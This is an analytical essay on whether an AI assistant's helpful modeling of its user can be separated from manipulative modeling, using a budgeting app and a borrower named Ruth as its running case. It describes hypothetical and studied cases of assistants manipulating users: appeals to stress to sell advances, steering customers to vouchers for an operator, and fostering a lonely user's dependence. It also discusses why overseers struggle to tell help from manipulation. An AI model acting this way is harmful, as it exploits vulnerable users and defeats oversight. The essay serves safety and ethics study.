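# Objections to the claim that helpful and manipulative user modeling are inseparable

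## What the inseparability argument claims

The inseparability argument comes from AI safety research and concerns assistants that adapt to their users. Its proponents claim that a system that can model a user's mind well enough to help can, for the same reason, manipulate the user, so developers cannot build the helpful ability without the harmful one. If they are right, every improvement in how well an assistant models people also makes it better able to exploit them, and protection has to come from something other than the design of the user model.

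Critics raise three main objections. Helping someone might require knowing their needs rather than the weaknesses a manipulator exploits. Most help might require hardly any knowledge of the person's mind. Or the argument might be true but unimportant, since nearly every useful capability also has harmful uses. The strength of each objection depends on what "inseparable" means, and proponents of the argument have used the word in different senses.

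### Terms and an example

A *user model* is whatever information a system represents about its user and uses to choose its output. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes several forms: a vector of numbers that condenses the user's past interactions, a small set of network weights tuned to the user, or notes in the text that the model processes before it answers. A *shallow* user model covers the request, the state of the task and general regularities about people. A *deep* one covers the individual user's beliefs, emotions, habits and susceptibilities.

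*Mental-state modeling*, which psychologists call theory of mind, means inferring a person's beliefs, wants, emotions and intentions and using them to predict behavior. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for classifying the abilities of AI systems, defines it similarly. *Manipulation* is influencing a person by means other than giving them good reasons, such as pressure, deception or exploiting a weakness. Philosophers disagree about its exact boundary, but this working definition covers the clear cases.

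Suppose the assistant in a budgeting app can read its user's bank account. The user, Ruth, is short of money most months and borrows when she is stressed. After a bad week at work she takes out a cash advance, a small loan against her next pay, and the fee makes the following month tighter. The app has a year of her transactions and messages, and the pattern is easy to find in them.

The assistant could use the same fact about Ruth to write either of two messages on a bad Thursday evening. It could tell her that her rent is safe, that she can move her phone bill to the day after payday, and that she later missed the money she paid as a fee on her last advance. Or it could tell her that she has had a horrible week, that she deserves a break, and that the money can be in her account in ten minutes.

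Ruth's rent money is a *need* because going without it harms her. Her habit of borrowing under stress is a *weakness*, a feature of her or her situation that someone can use to influence her choice without good reasons. The habit becomes a *lever* once the app uses it to sell her an advance, regardless of the advance's merits.

As in this example, a real business that advises a person on money can also profit when that person borrows. A complaint by the US consumer-protection agency, the FTC (2025), describes Cleo AI, a company that sells cash advances through its own personal finance app. Cleo agreed to pay $17 million to settle the case, the FTC announced. The charges concern obstacles to cancelling and misleading claims about the size and speed of the advances, so they are not evidence that anyone modeled users' moods. A business like this is the *operator*: it deploys the assistant and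 writes its standing instructions, which the user normally never sees.

### The argument in premises

The usual starting point is a short essay by Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), *Thoughts on Human Models*. Ramana Kumar was then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety. They wrote about artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with broad abilities at or above the human level. They wanted safety researchers to put more work into designs without *human models*, which included models that a system learns from what people say, do and approve of, and models that imitate human thinking.

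Their argument about manipulation takes up only two short paragraphs. Developers would object if an advanced system did things such as breaking into secure systems, hiding its activity or manipulating its overseers. A good psychological model of people makes all of these much easier, because the system can use it to predict what mistakes people might make, which loopholes they might overlook and how they would react to its behavior. They conclude that human modeling is "very close to human manipulation in design space."

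*Design space* here means the set of all systems that engineers might build, arranged so that similar designs are near each other. Kumar and Garrabrant want every design near the intended one to be safe too, because developers make mistakes and the first very capable system may differ a little from what they intended. If a manipulative design is near the helpful one, a modest error could produce a manipulative system.

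Applied to assistants, and with the steps written out, the argument looks like this:

1. To help a person well, an assistant has to model that person's mental states.
2. A model good enough for that purpose also contains what a manipulator needs: the mistakes the person tends to make, the things they overlook, and how they respond to different messages.
3. So a system that uses the model to help and a system that uses it to manipulate differ only slightly in design.
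4. Differences that small arise by accident, or because somebody wants them.
5. Therefore whoever builds the helpful assistant has built, or very nearly built, a manipulative one.

Kumar and Garrabrant give no formula, but a simple one makes the step to premise 3 easier to see. Write *u* for the user model, *m* for a message the assistant could send, and *c* for a choice Ruth could make afterwards. A *response model*, p(c | m, u), gives the probability of each choice after each message. Suppose the helpful assistant picks the message with the highest value of

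Σ p(c | m, u) · B(c),

summed over her possible choices, where B(c) is how much a choice benefits Ruth. Now replace B with G, the lender's gain. The same program picks the message that sells the most advances. All the parts that took data and skill to build sit in p, and the swap leaves p alone. A sign error would be worse still: with −B in place of B, the program searches for the messages that hurt her most. Kumar and Garrabrant use a flipped sign as their own toy example of how badly a small bug could turn out in a system whose objective refers to human preferences.

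Using the formula concedes a lot to the argument, because it treats help as steering Ruth's responses. A program that ranked messages only by their predicted effect would ignore whether they gave her good reasons, even if B stood for her real interests. Much of the dispute is about whether to accept this view of help. Someone who thinks help means informing Ruth and leaving the decision to her would say an assistant shouldn't compute p at all.

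Kumar and Garrabrant give premise 1 the least support. They admit that it is not obvious how to put a system without human models to good use, and that even designing a city's transit network is hard to specify without modeling the people who will ride it. But they wrote the essay to encourage research on systems that avoid human models, for tasks such as proving theorems, so they clearly do not think all useful work requires them. They also say that they do not intend their arguments to be decisive. They hold that modeling people is close to manipulating them, which leaves open how much modeling a given kind of help requires.

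For assistants, the case for premise 1 comes mostly from developers' practice. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) is a method for training a language model on simulated users whose mental states evolve during a conversation. One model, the "oracle", writes replies with access to the simulated user's state. A student model then learns from those replies without that access, so it has to infer what it can from the conversation. The method makes sense only if one assumes that better modeling of users' minds produces better replies. Gârbacea reports that personalized models beat unpersonalized ones by 15 to 30% on LaMP, a 2024 benchmark for personalized text generation. That supports the value of user models in general, but it is weaker support for premise 1, because matching someone's taste in text is very different from inferring her current mental state, such as anxiety.

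### Later versions

In *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024), Google researcher Winnie Street applies the argument to the large language models behind today's chatbots rather than to future general intelligence. A user who asks for help with a tax return might want an adviser, a walkthrough of the form or an explanation of how filing works, and a system that infers the intention can give the right answer. A system can also pitch its explanation to what a person already understands and soften its tone for someone in distress. But the same sensitivity to what users believe, and could come to believe, also makes it possible to deceive or manipulate them. Street cites studies suggesting that human deception, too, depends on foreseeing and influencing another person's mental state. Manipulation could emerge by accident, or developers could exploit this sensitivity for money and bad actors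 for worse ends, so premise 4 covers both accidental and deliberate manipulation.

Street's conclusion is more cautious than the word "inseparable" suggests. Street argues that the risks of manipulation grow as inferences about users get more accurate, and that many of the risks and benefits are "likely to be intertwined" in advanced systems. But Street also asks for a framework to sort helpful from harmful adaptation, and so apparently thinks the two can be distinguished.

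A year later, Ward (2025) made the same point in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*. The paper is mainly about when an AI system would count as a person, and Ward treats theory of mind as one of the conditions. Systems with more theory of mind understand people's goals better, more or less by definition, and so are more capable of acting on them. But Ward calls theory of mind "in a sense, 'dual-use'", meaning usable for both beneficial and harmful ends, because manipulation and deception require it.

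The last step does not follow from Ward's claim that manipulation requires theory of mind. The inseparability argument needs the converse, that a system with enough theory of mind to help can also manipulate, but someone might read people well and persuade them badly. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, lists theory of mind as supporting prediction, coordination and manipulation, but it also lists other preconditions for deception, including long-term planning and persuasion. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* likewise has separate entries for theory of mind and deception. However, a chat assistant already writes fluent advice addressed to one person, which is much of what a manipulator would need besides the user model. The gap between modeling users well enough to help them and being able to manipulate them is therefore probably narrow for a budgeting assistant, though real for a system that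 only detects moods.

Ward does not treat every skill in this area as equally double-edged, either, and recommends progress on those that favor honest cooperation over deception, such as trusted mediators and reputation systems. Gârbacea goes further and recommends personalization. Gârbacea concedes that systems that learn individual preferences gain "powerful capabilities for manipulation", and presents the opposing view that these risks are built into any system that adapts to individual psychology, but thinks safeguards and user control can make the danger manageable. So premises 2 and 3 have supporters on both sides of the practical question.

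### Three senses of "inseparable"

An assistant can use the same information to help a user or to manipulate them. Ruth's record of borrowing under stress lets the assistant warn her in time, and it also lets the assistant choose which evening to offer her a loan. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an airline customer says that money is extremely tight. The assistant advises taking a refund when the operator has set no goal, but when the operator wants vouchers promoted, it uses the remark as a reason to take a smaller voucher. Inseparability in this sense comes in degrees, because some facts may be useful only for helping, and a developer could keep those and discard the rest.

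*The same skill serves both helpful and manipulative ends.* Suppose the developer deletes everything the app has stored about Ruth each night. When she opens it on Thursday and types a curt, worried message, a system good at modeling mental states can infer much of the deleted record from that message alone. Deleting a stored fact is easier than removing the ability to infer it again. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) is relevant here because it includes tests in which language models plan actions that will lead others to hold particular beliefs, some true and some false. For instance, an assistant might show a user current flight data so that the user realizes a friend's plane will be late. Recent models completed many of the tasks and did better when the target belief was true. That is a little encouraging, since the skill is evidently not equally strong in both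 directions. But it may only mean that false beliefs are harder to produce when the evidence contradicts them, and the models could still use the same planning ability for either purpose.

*An overseer cannot tell the two uses apart.* An overseer is any person or tool that checks what a system is doing and can stop it. An engineer who could see some of the assistant's internal processing on Thursday evening might find that it has represented Ruth as stressed, predicted that she is close to borrowing, and estimated how she would react to a warm message. All of this could come before either the helpful message or the sales pitch.

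In a conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, Garrabrant later said that he chiefly meant this last sense (transcript in Bensinger, 2021, *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*). His main concern was whether people overseeing a system can distinguish the two behaviors, though he also thinks they are close in the sense that a system that models people might spontaneously start manipulating them. He guessed that with perhaps twenty years of serious effort, overseers might learn to tell whether a very advanced system is thinking about physics or about humans. He saw no hope of telling whether a system is trying to manipulate a human or modeling the human for legitimate reasons. He would therefore draw the line around human modeling as a whole, because an overseer could check that line.

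Garrabrant says the 2019 essay left out this reason, although it does contain a related one. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine testing an AI-designed transit plan by looking at it. If the system has no model of human judgment, a plan that looks good is decent evidence that the plan is good. If the system does have one, the plan may look good because the system has fitted it to what people approve of. That worry is about judging a system's outputs, while Garrabrant's later one is about interpreting what happens inside it.

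Shah agreed that a system is harder to oversee when its legitimate work is close to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic that oversight could cope. He thinks that how much a system models people depends largely on its task. The two also noted that supervising a system's reasoning, and not only its results, gives the system information about humans. Such supervision is the obvious way to catch manipulation, but some of that information could help the system manipulate people.

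Garrabrant's diagnosis applies to the budgeting assistant better than his remedy does. He could imagine keeping a physics system away from human modeling altogether, but a budgeting assistant has to model its user because its whole subject is what a particular person does with her money. If overseers really cannot distinguish helpful from manipulative user modeling, then Ruth's assistant is on the wrong side of the only line he trusts, the one between systems that model people and systems that don't.

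Inseparability can hold in one of these senses but not in another. Ruth's borrowing record might be useful for both help and manipulation, yet an auditor could easily tell the two apart, for instance because the assistant recommends advances only when the lender pays a commission. Help and manipulation could also draw on quite different information that the network stores in a form nobody can read. Evidence against one sense therefore need not weaken the others.

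### Where the objections strike

One objection to premise 2 is that helping someone involves modeling her needs, while manipulating her involves modeling her weaknesses. It mainly challenges the claim that help and manipulation use the same information. If the facts that help Ruth are different from the facts that would trap her, developers can keep the useful ones. The objection applies to the other senses of inseparability only with further assumptions. Predicting Ruth's needs and predicting her susceptibilities would have to be different skills. For oversight, an engineer would have to be able to see the difference, so that finding a model of her weaknesses could be a warning sign.

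Those who think a shallow user model is enough for most help deny premise 1. They argue that the app never needs the record of Ruth's moods, so it would hold nothing for a lender to use. Overseers would also find it easier to check that a deep user model is absent than to judge what one is for. This proposal is close to a smaller version of Garrabrant's own remedy that a consumer product could adopt. Shared skill is harder for it to address, because a general-purpose language model may still be able to infer stress from a curt message however little the app stores about Ruth.

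The dual-use objection accepts the argument's premises and conclusion but denies that the conclusion matters. It distinguishes what a system can do, its *capability*, from what it tends to do, its *propensity*, and holds that the capabilities of nearly any useful technology, including user modeling, are harmful in the wrong hands. The fact that helpful and manipulative user modeling share information and skill does little to weaken this objection, because a kitchen knife can also be used to help or to harm. An overseer's inability to tell the uses apart is a bigger problem for it, because people usually live with dual-use tools by watching how others use them.

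## First objection: help models needs, manipulation models weaknesses

An assistant helping Ruth with her budget has to know when her rent is due and how much she can spare before then. A lender trying to sell her an expensive advance wants to know that she borrows after bad weeks at work. These look like different facts. If they are, premise 2 of the inseparability argument is false, since it holds that the helper's model already contains what a manipulator needs.

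The objector can draw on several philosophers who define manipulation by its use of weaknesses, though mostly without AI in mind.

### Definitions that mention weakness

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". On that definition, nobody can manipulate Ruth online unless she has a vulnerability to exploit. Joel Rudinow came to a similar view in 1978, according to Robert Noggle's survey *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026). Rudinow started from a definition that listed deception, pressure and playing on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator directs it at a supposed weakness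 that will leave the target unable to resist, so he dropped pressure as a separate item.

Allen Wood's account of exploitation, a closely related idea, also depends on weakness. In *Exploitation* (1995), Wood says that to exploit a person is to make use of her or her capacities by taking advantage of a vulnerability. He does not think exploitation is wrong by definition. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) points out that we don't condemn a chess player for exploiting a hole in the opponent's defense. Wood also separates playing on someone's trait from securing an advantage by doing so. A lender who pushes an advance on Ruth on a bad Thursday does both, playing on her stress and securing a fee, but it is also possible to play on a weakness for somebody else's benefit.

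Needs seem to be different. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, contrasts the need for rent money or a friend, which matters when people decide what to do, with the need for a match to light a cigarette. On Colton's analysis, having a need means that the expected quality of your life depends on whether you get the thing. Garrett Thomson's test suits the objector even better. According to Metapsychology's review of *The Philosophy of Need*, Thomson holds that a fundamental need cannot rest on a desire that the person would be better off without, such as an addict's desire for a drug. Ruth's need for rent money passes this test, but her urge to borrow on bad evenings does not.

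The objector can argue that needs give people reasons to act. If Ruth's rent is due on Monday, she has a reason to keep the rent money, and an assistant that points this out appeals to her judgment. Her weaknesses are the situations in which she doesn't act on her reasons, and an assistant could know all of her reasons without knowing what those situations are. Overseers could then treat a system's representation of someone's weaknesses as a warning sign of manipulation.

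The objection is weakest at its first step, the claim that manipulating someone requires using a weakness. Michael Klenk denies this claim. He defines manipulation as influence in which the manipulator picks a method without regard to whether it shows the target any reason to do what the manipulator wants. His example in *Rethinking Manipulation* is a person who shares fake news mainly to show which group they belong to. This person doesn't choose the story to reveal reasons to readers or to use any particular reader's weakness. Klenk used to call this indifference "carelessness", but dropped the word because it suggested laziness, and manipulators are often cunning. In *(Online) Manipulation* he also rejects the idea that manipulation must be hidden. Noggle likewise thinks that defining manipulation as covert influence is too narrow, since people usually notice nagging and guilt trips, and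 we still call them manipulation.

Klenk's view matters here because some systems could manipulate people without anything like a list of their weaknesses. Noggle imagines a program that tries different notifications and page layouts and keeps whichever raises sales or votes. It could easily settle on influences that we would call manipulative if a human had chosen them. The program could learn that a certain message at a certain hour sells advances to a certain group of customers without storing an entry such as "borrows when stressed".

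One could reply that whatever made those messages work was a weakness, whether or not anyone labeled it. That is probably right, and it preserves the definition of Susser and his colleagues. But if weaknesses can go unlabeled, the overseer can't count on recognizing a model of them on sight. A lie about the fee raises a similar difficulty. It would work on almost anyone, so the liar needs to know very little about Ruth. Calling her ignorance of the true fee a "weakness" preserves the definition but makes the word cover nearly everything.

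### The helper and the lender compared

The earlier formula includes an undefended assumption that the helper and the lender share a response model. The objector disputes this, so it helps to write out what the helper and the lender each have to know.

Let *t* stand for the user's type, meaning the facts about her that affect either what is good for her or how she reacts. The response model is then P(c | m, t). The helper still picks the message with the highest value of

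Σ P(c | m, t) · U(c, t),

where U(c, t) is how well a choice turns out for her, and the manipulator puts V(c), its own payoff, in place of U.

The objector is right that only the helper requires U, the model of Ruth's needs. The lender can do without it, except insofar as Ruth's ruin would stop her from repaying. V is trivial by comparison, because a lender knows its own fees. But both the helper and the lender can use P, which includes her weaknesses.

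Suppose, using invented numbers, that the app could offer Ruth an advance that would earn the lender $50 but leave her $200 worse off after the fee and the resulting late charges. If she declines, neither of them gains or loses anything. Ruth is stressed, and the app can send her one of three messages: a plain comparison of the advance with her other options, an appeal to her stress ("you deserve a break"), or advice to wait a day before deciding.

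| Message | Chance that Ruth accepts | Expected effect on Ruth | Expected gain for the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 0.10 | −$20 | $5 |
| Appeal to stress | 0.40 | −$80 | $20 |
| Advice to wait a day | 0.05 | −$10 | $2.50 |

A lender and a helper can use the same column of probabilities to choose what to send a user. The lender sends an appeal to the user's stress, and the helper sends advice to wait.

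To see what knowing about her stress is worth, we need to know what the lender and the helper would do without that knowledge. Suppose nine in ten of the app's customers are calm, and for them the advance covers a real gap and is worth $40 on balance. These customers accept it with probability 0.10 after the comparison, 0.05 after the advice to wait and 0.03 after the appeal to stress, which makes no sense to them. A lender or helper who cannot tell calm customers from stressed ones does best by sending everyone the plain comparison. The lender then earns an average of $5 per customer, and the average customer gains $1.60.

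If the lender and the helper can both find out who is stressed, the lender switches those customers to the appeal and earns $6.50 on average. The helper switches them to the advice to wait, and the average customer gains $2.60. For each stressed customer, the information is worth $15 to the lender when the lender uses it and $10 to the customer when the helper uses it.

So in this example, an assistant that ignores Ruth's weakness, as the objector recommends, serves her worse. I think this is the basic problem for the objection. An obvious worry is that nobody has a table like this one for real people, but there is some evidence that models can produce a rough version. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people talk to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about an everyday question such as whether to start investing. The participants rated a related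 belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers then asked language models to predict how far each rating had moved. The predictions correlated with the real shifts at about 0.3 to 0.5, which accounts for roughly a tenth to a quarter of the variation, and they systematically underestimated how much people moved. These are forecasts of belief after a whole conversation, while P is a forecast of choice after one message. Still, a seller does not need accurate probabilities, because it only has to rank the messages correctly more often than chance.

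### When a need is itself a weakness

The objector's division also has a problem on the manipulation side, because a manipulator can use a person's needs. If the quality of Ruth's life depends on having her rent money, as Colton's analysis implies, then whoever can supply or withhold that money has power over her. Wood recalls a passage in Marx's early notebooks in which people under private property see one another's needs only as sources of dependence and power. On pressure, Noggle makes the more limited point that financial, social or emotional desperation may leave a person especially open to threats that would make a shaky situation worse.

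The app could tell Ruth that her rent is due on Monday, that she is short, and that she will lose her flat unless she takes the advance tonight. If the last part is false, or the app leaves out that her landlord allows a week's grace, it has used her need for a home to influence her choice. It does this without any knowledge of her moods, using the due date and the shortfall, which are facts the objector wanted to keep.

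One version of this reply proves too much, because if every need were a weakness, a baker would be exploiting hungry customers. The claim that all market exchange is exploitative seems to Wood "simply wrong". He also sees no exploitation in a well-known example by the economist John Roemer, in which one person borrows from another because he prefers to work and consume more, since neither is vulnerable to the other. A need seems to become a weakness when the person cannot meet it alone and somebody else gets to set the terms. Ruth is in that position on the Friday before rent day, but not for most of the month.

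Using a need this way also isn't always manipulation. Suppose she really is short on rent, nobody will give her a grace period, and the lender honestly states a terrible price. Taking the advance may then be the best thing she can do. The lender has given her a true and sufficient reason but has still taken advantage of her. Wood thinks most of us find exploitation objectionable even when people consent to it. One of his examples of state interference is the law's refusal to help lenders collect usurious interest. That remedy applies to the terms of the loan and not to what the lender knows about the borrower. This seems sensible, since it would be hard to lend to people in need without finding out that they are in need.

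Companionship is a harder case than money, because the assistant can supply a version of it. Shen and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a chatbot that they feel alone and have no one to talk to. A chatbot with a hidden incentive to increase dependence might offer to be the one place the user comes to, and mention that it knows the user is introverted. A chatbot with a benign incentive could offer support and encourage the user to rely on other people. Loneliness passes Thomson's test, since nobody would call the wish for a friend a craving that we'd be better off without. But this need makes the manipulative reply effective, so an assistant that modeled only needs could still write it.

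### Weaknesses that a helper has to know

Some helpers can hardly do their job without studying weaknesses. A tutor is a mild example. Imagine a pupil who believes that a quarter is more than a third, because four is more than three. A tutor who doesn't know about this mistake may spend an hour on the wrong explanation. A shopkeeper who knows about it can sell the pupil the smaller share at the larger price. (How often tutors really diagnose mistakes of this kind, as opposed to teaching well without doing so, is a matter for the next objection.)

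A clinician who treats a gambler asks what sets off a relapse. The triggers may be payday, an argument at home or a big match on television. The clinician and the patient need this list to plan for those times. An online casino would want the same list to decide when to send bonus offers.

Fraud prevention is the clearest example of a need that is also a weakness. A bank would like to warn the customers who tend to believe callers claiming to be from the bank. They need the warning because of that tendency, so the bank has to model it to know whom to warn, and a fraudster would pay for the same list of names.

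These examples suggest a general argument against the objector. If a person has a weakness that someone can use to harm her, she needs protection from that harm. A complete model of her needs would therefore include her weaknesses. This is consistent with Thomson's test. Ruth's urge to borrow is not a need, but her need to keep her rent money safe from that urge passes the test, and no one can fully describe that need without describing the urge.

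The objector can fairly answer part of this. A tutor who knows what a pupil gets wrong about fractions can cheat her over fractions but not much else, and learns nothing from this about how she reacts to guilt or flattery. A bank can warn every customer about fake callers without profiling anyone, though most people don't need the warnings and may learn to ignore them. The clinician's case is harder for the objector, because a list of triggers that covered every gambler would be too long to be useful, and a list specific to one gambler is dangerous in the wrong hands. The overlap between helping and manipulating therefore varies a lot with the kind of help. Budgeting help for someone who borrows under stress is closer to the clinician's case.

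People with good aims can exploit weaknesses too. Noggle describes a woman, Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend resorts to a manipulative tactic to keep her from returning. The manipulation serves Tonya's need and supports her own decision, and Noggle finds it plausible that it was justified on balance, though it would still have been better to find another way. In Wood's similar example about exploitation, a patriot under foreign occupation blackmails a collaborating official into helping the resistance, and may gain nothing personally.

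The objection ties needs to helpers and weaknesses to manipulators, but this division is awkward. In the formulas, the helper and the manipulator differ only in whether they use U or V, and the examples show that a person can use U and still manipulate.

### Which weaknesses a helper can ignore

The objector's best reply is that helpers need to know about some of a user's weaknesses but not others. Perhaps Ruth tends to agree with anyone who has just complimented her. It's hard to see how a budgeting assistant would use that information to help her. If it isn't relevant to any legitimate task, a developer can delete it, and a manipulator who later gets hold of the system will have less to use.

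But the formulas don't support this as they stand. Suppose a calm customer has a weakness for compliments, and opening with praise raises the chance that she takes the advance from 0.10 to 0.25. The lender's expected gain rises from $5 to $12.50. The advance is worth $40 to her, so her expected gain also rises, from $4 to $10, and a helper who follows the formula will flatter her into taking it. In general, anything that influences a person's choice is useful to anyone who cares what she chooses, so a helper who simply wants the best outcome can use every means of influence that a manipulator can.

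For the same reason, the helper in the formula would count as a manipulator on Klenk's definition. It advised Ruth to wait because that message had the lowest acceptance rate. If a false scare story about the lender had brought the rate down to 0.02, it would have sent that instead. The philosopher Claudia Mills, whom Noggle quotes, describes manipulators as people who treat reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", and this helper does the same, even though it aims to serve Ruth's interests.

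So the objector needs a second condition on help besides the good aim. The helper must first rule out every message that gives the user no honest reason relevant to her decision, then choose among the rest by expected benefit. This rules out the compliment, because being a sensible person with lovely taste is no reason to borrow. It also rules out the scare story and the appeal to stress. It allows the advice to wait as long as that advice gives Ruth real reasons, such as that she regretted the fee last time and that the advance will still be available tomorrow.

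With this condition in place, the rejoinder works. Knowing that a customer likes compliments no longer changes any message the helper would send, so the fact is worth nothing to the helper and $7.50 to the lender, and a developer can delete it without losing any help. Knowing that Ruth is stressed is still worth $10 to her, because it makes the advice to wait the better of two honest messages. The test separates the two facts by what each is worth to a helper who sticks to reasons, which seems to me a better criterion than whether a fact describes a need or a weakness.

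How much a developer could delete under this test depends heavily on the product. A budgeting app has few tasks and can probably discard a lot. A program that coaches people to stand up to salespeople has a reason to record that a user is susceptible to compliments. A general assistant might serve as both a tutor and something like a counselor, so it has some legitimate use for almost any fact about its user, and its developers could delete very little.

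### Helping without predicting the choice

A more radical reply is that the helper should inform Ruth, leave the decision to her and never consult P. Such a helper ranks messages by what they would teach her. It needs to know what she already knows and what an advance would cost someone in her position (part of U), but not how likely she is to accept.

In the example this helper sends the plain comparison and Ruth accepts with probability 0.10. Her expected loss is $20, compared with $10 if the helper advises her to wait. Refusing to predict her choice therefore costs her $10 on average, and defenders of this view should admit it. Some of them would say that $10 is a reasonable price for not having a machine steer you. Ruth could also get most of it back by telling the app, on a calm Sunday, to remind her to wait whenever she asks for an advance late in the evening. The app needs only a clock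 to do this, and it would be carrying out her own plan, much as Tonya's friend would have done if she had asked him beforehand to talk her out of going back.

Critics will say that no one can inform a person neutrally. Noggle cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. A surgeon has to give one figure or the other, or both in some order. That doesn't mean the surgeon may as well choose the wording that produces the decision the surgeon prefers. Noggle compares this to a passenger on a packed subway car who is bound to bump into people and uses that as cover to shove a rival for a job out of the door. An assistant could pick its wording by a fixed rule, such as always giving both figures with the worse one first, without calculating which version Ruth would respond to.

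A less obvious difficulty is that to inform someone well, you have to predict what she will believe after hearing you, as the tutor constantly does. If a system can predict what Ruth will believe and knows what she wants, it can work out much of what she will choose, so it has not really given up P.

But it has only part of P, and the missing part is the one a manipulator would value most. The appeal to stress tells Ruth nothing new about the advance, so a model that predicted her choices only from her beliefs and wants would predict that the message has no effect. The actual effect is 0.40, four times that of the plain comparison, and it comes entirely from the part of Ruth that does not respond to reasons. A helper that only informs never needs that number. If the objection has a sound core, I think it is that predicting how a person will understand a message is different from predicting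 how she will give way to one, and only the first is indispensable for helping her.

The practical value of the difference depends on how hard the missing part is to fill in. Noggle's imagined program would learn it by trial and error, given enough customers. A language model may not even need the trials, because the idea that tired, unhappy people give in to "you deserve a break" is common knowledge. In either case, the objector would be right to distinguish two kinds of prediction, but no system would have one without the other.

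The distinction between needs and weaknesses is less useful to an overseer than it first looked. A record of relapse triggers is normal in a clinic's system, so the presence of weaknesses proves little. The wording of messages may not reveal much either. When Shen and colleagues applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion to their conversations, the scores were barely related to how much people's beliefs had changed. A missing U would be stronger evidence of manipulation. It would be hard to think of an innocent explanation for a system that held detailed predictions of when Ruth will say yes but no estimate of what saying yes does to her. Finding both would not show that the system is safe, since a system built to help her would contain both, and so would the same system after its operator instructed it to sell more advances.

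## Second objection: most help needs only a shallow user model

Ruth mostly asks her budgeting app things like when her phone bill is due or how much she can spend before Friday. The app can answer from her account data and a calendar, without modeling her moods. An app that did only this would hold little that its operator could use against her.

People who raise this objection deny premise 1 of the inseparability argument, the claim that an assistant has to model a person's mental states to help her well. They point out that a request usually specifies what would count as success. Someone who asks for a recipe in metric units, or for a train that arrives before nine, has already done so. A programmer who asks for a change that makes a failing test pass has also provided a way to check the result. The assistant still has to know what people generally mean by such words, but a shallow user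 model is enough for that. The claim that most help is like this rests on an impression of how people use assistants rather than a count, so the strength of the objection depends on how well it identifies the kinds of help that need a deeper model.

### The job and the training method

Shah's argument in his conversation with Garrabrant supports this objection. He suggested a scale from 0 to 10 for how much a system models people, with physics near the bottom and sales and marketing near the top. He claimed that a system's place on the scale depends mainly on the job people give it, and much less on how they train it. He mentioned AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of superhuman scientific work that doesn't depend on human input.

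The training method still matters somewhat, since the two agreed that supervising a system's reasoning gives it information about people. Shah guessed that such feedback would increase that information tenfold for physics (he said he had made up the number) and by about 1% for sales, presumably because selling requires learning about people anyway.

A general assistant has no fixed place on this scale, because users give it a new job with each request. Answering Ruth's question about her phone bill falls close to physics on it. Selling her an advance counts as sales, and an app instructed to do that could use information about her moods whatever she typed. So if Shah is right, an auditor who finds a deep user model in an app that only answers questions about bills has learned something about what the operator wants the app to do.

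### Giving people control instead of guessing their goals

Premise 1 looks more plausible when the user hasn't said what she wants. The usual approach is *goal inference*, in which the assistant estimates her goal from what she does and acts on the estimate. One line of research tries to do without the estimate by having the assistant increase how much her actions can affect what happens next, leaving the choice of goal to her.

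Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, measured this with a quantity called *empowerment*, the channel capacity between a person's actions and the later state of the world. Channel capacity is a term from information theory for the most information that a channel, such as a phone line, can carry. Here the person's actions *A* go in at one end and a later state *S* comes out at the other:

E(s) = max I(A; S | s), where I(A; S | s) = H(S | s) − H(S | A, s).

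*s* is the present situation, and H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. H(S | s) is the uncertainty about how things will turn out, and H(S | A, s) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the person did. The difference is how much her actions determine the outcome. The maximum is taken over all the ways she might choose her actions, so empowerment measures what she could do, not what she is likely to do. A slot machine has many possible outcomes, but it gives the player almost no empowerment because her actions barely affect which one occurs. If chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states she can reach.

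Du and colleagues illustrate the idea with a person in front of several closed doors and a robot that can open them. She is heading for door C. A robot that relies on goal inference wrongly infers that she wants door B and opens it. A robot that maximizes her empowerment opens both B and C. Opening door A or D would not increase her empowerment, because A is too small for her and D leads to the same place as C.

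The test used a simulated grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, and an agent could move the blocks without knowing where the person wanted to go. In one set of trials, the person started in the center with a block on each side. When the goal-inferring agent had two candidate goals and one was right, the person always reached the goal, in 2.6 steps on average. The success rate fell to 55% when neither candidate was right and to 50% when every square was a candidate. Often the agent had moved a block onto the true goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the agent no new information, so both stayed stuck. With the empowerment agent, the person always reached the goal but needed 4.8 steps.

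In a second experiment, twenty human participants played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site, with a software copilot that could not see the site. They landed successfully 17% of the time with a copilot trained only on landing, and 33% of the time when its training also rewarded a rough stand-in for the player's empowerment. The extra reward had to be small, because when Du and colleagues set it too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, presumably because a lander in the air can still go anywhere.

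*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) changed the measure so that it depends on how the person actually behaves. Its *effective empowerment* is the information that the person's current action carries about later states, summed over time with later moments counting for less. To estimate it, the method learns two forecasts of later states, one that takes account of the person's latest action and one that ignores it. A larger gap between the forecasts means that the action mattered more, and the method rewards the assistant for this gap.

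They also proved a result that connects control to getting what one wants. If J is the reward that the person achieves on average, and β measures how reliably she picks better actions over worse ones, then over a long enough horizon

√E ≤ (β/e) · J.

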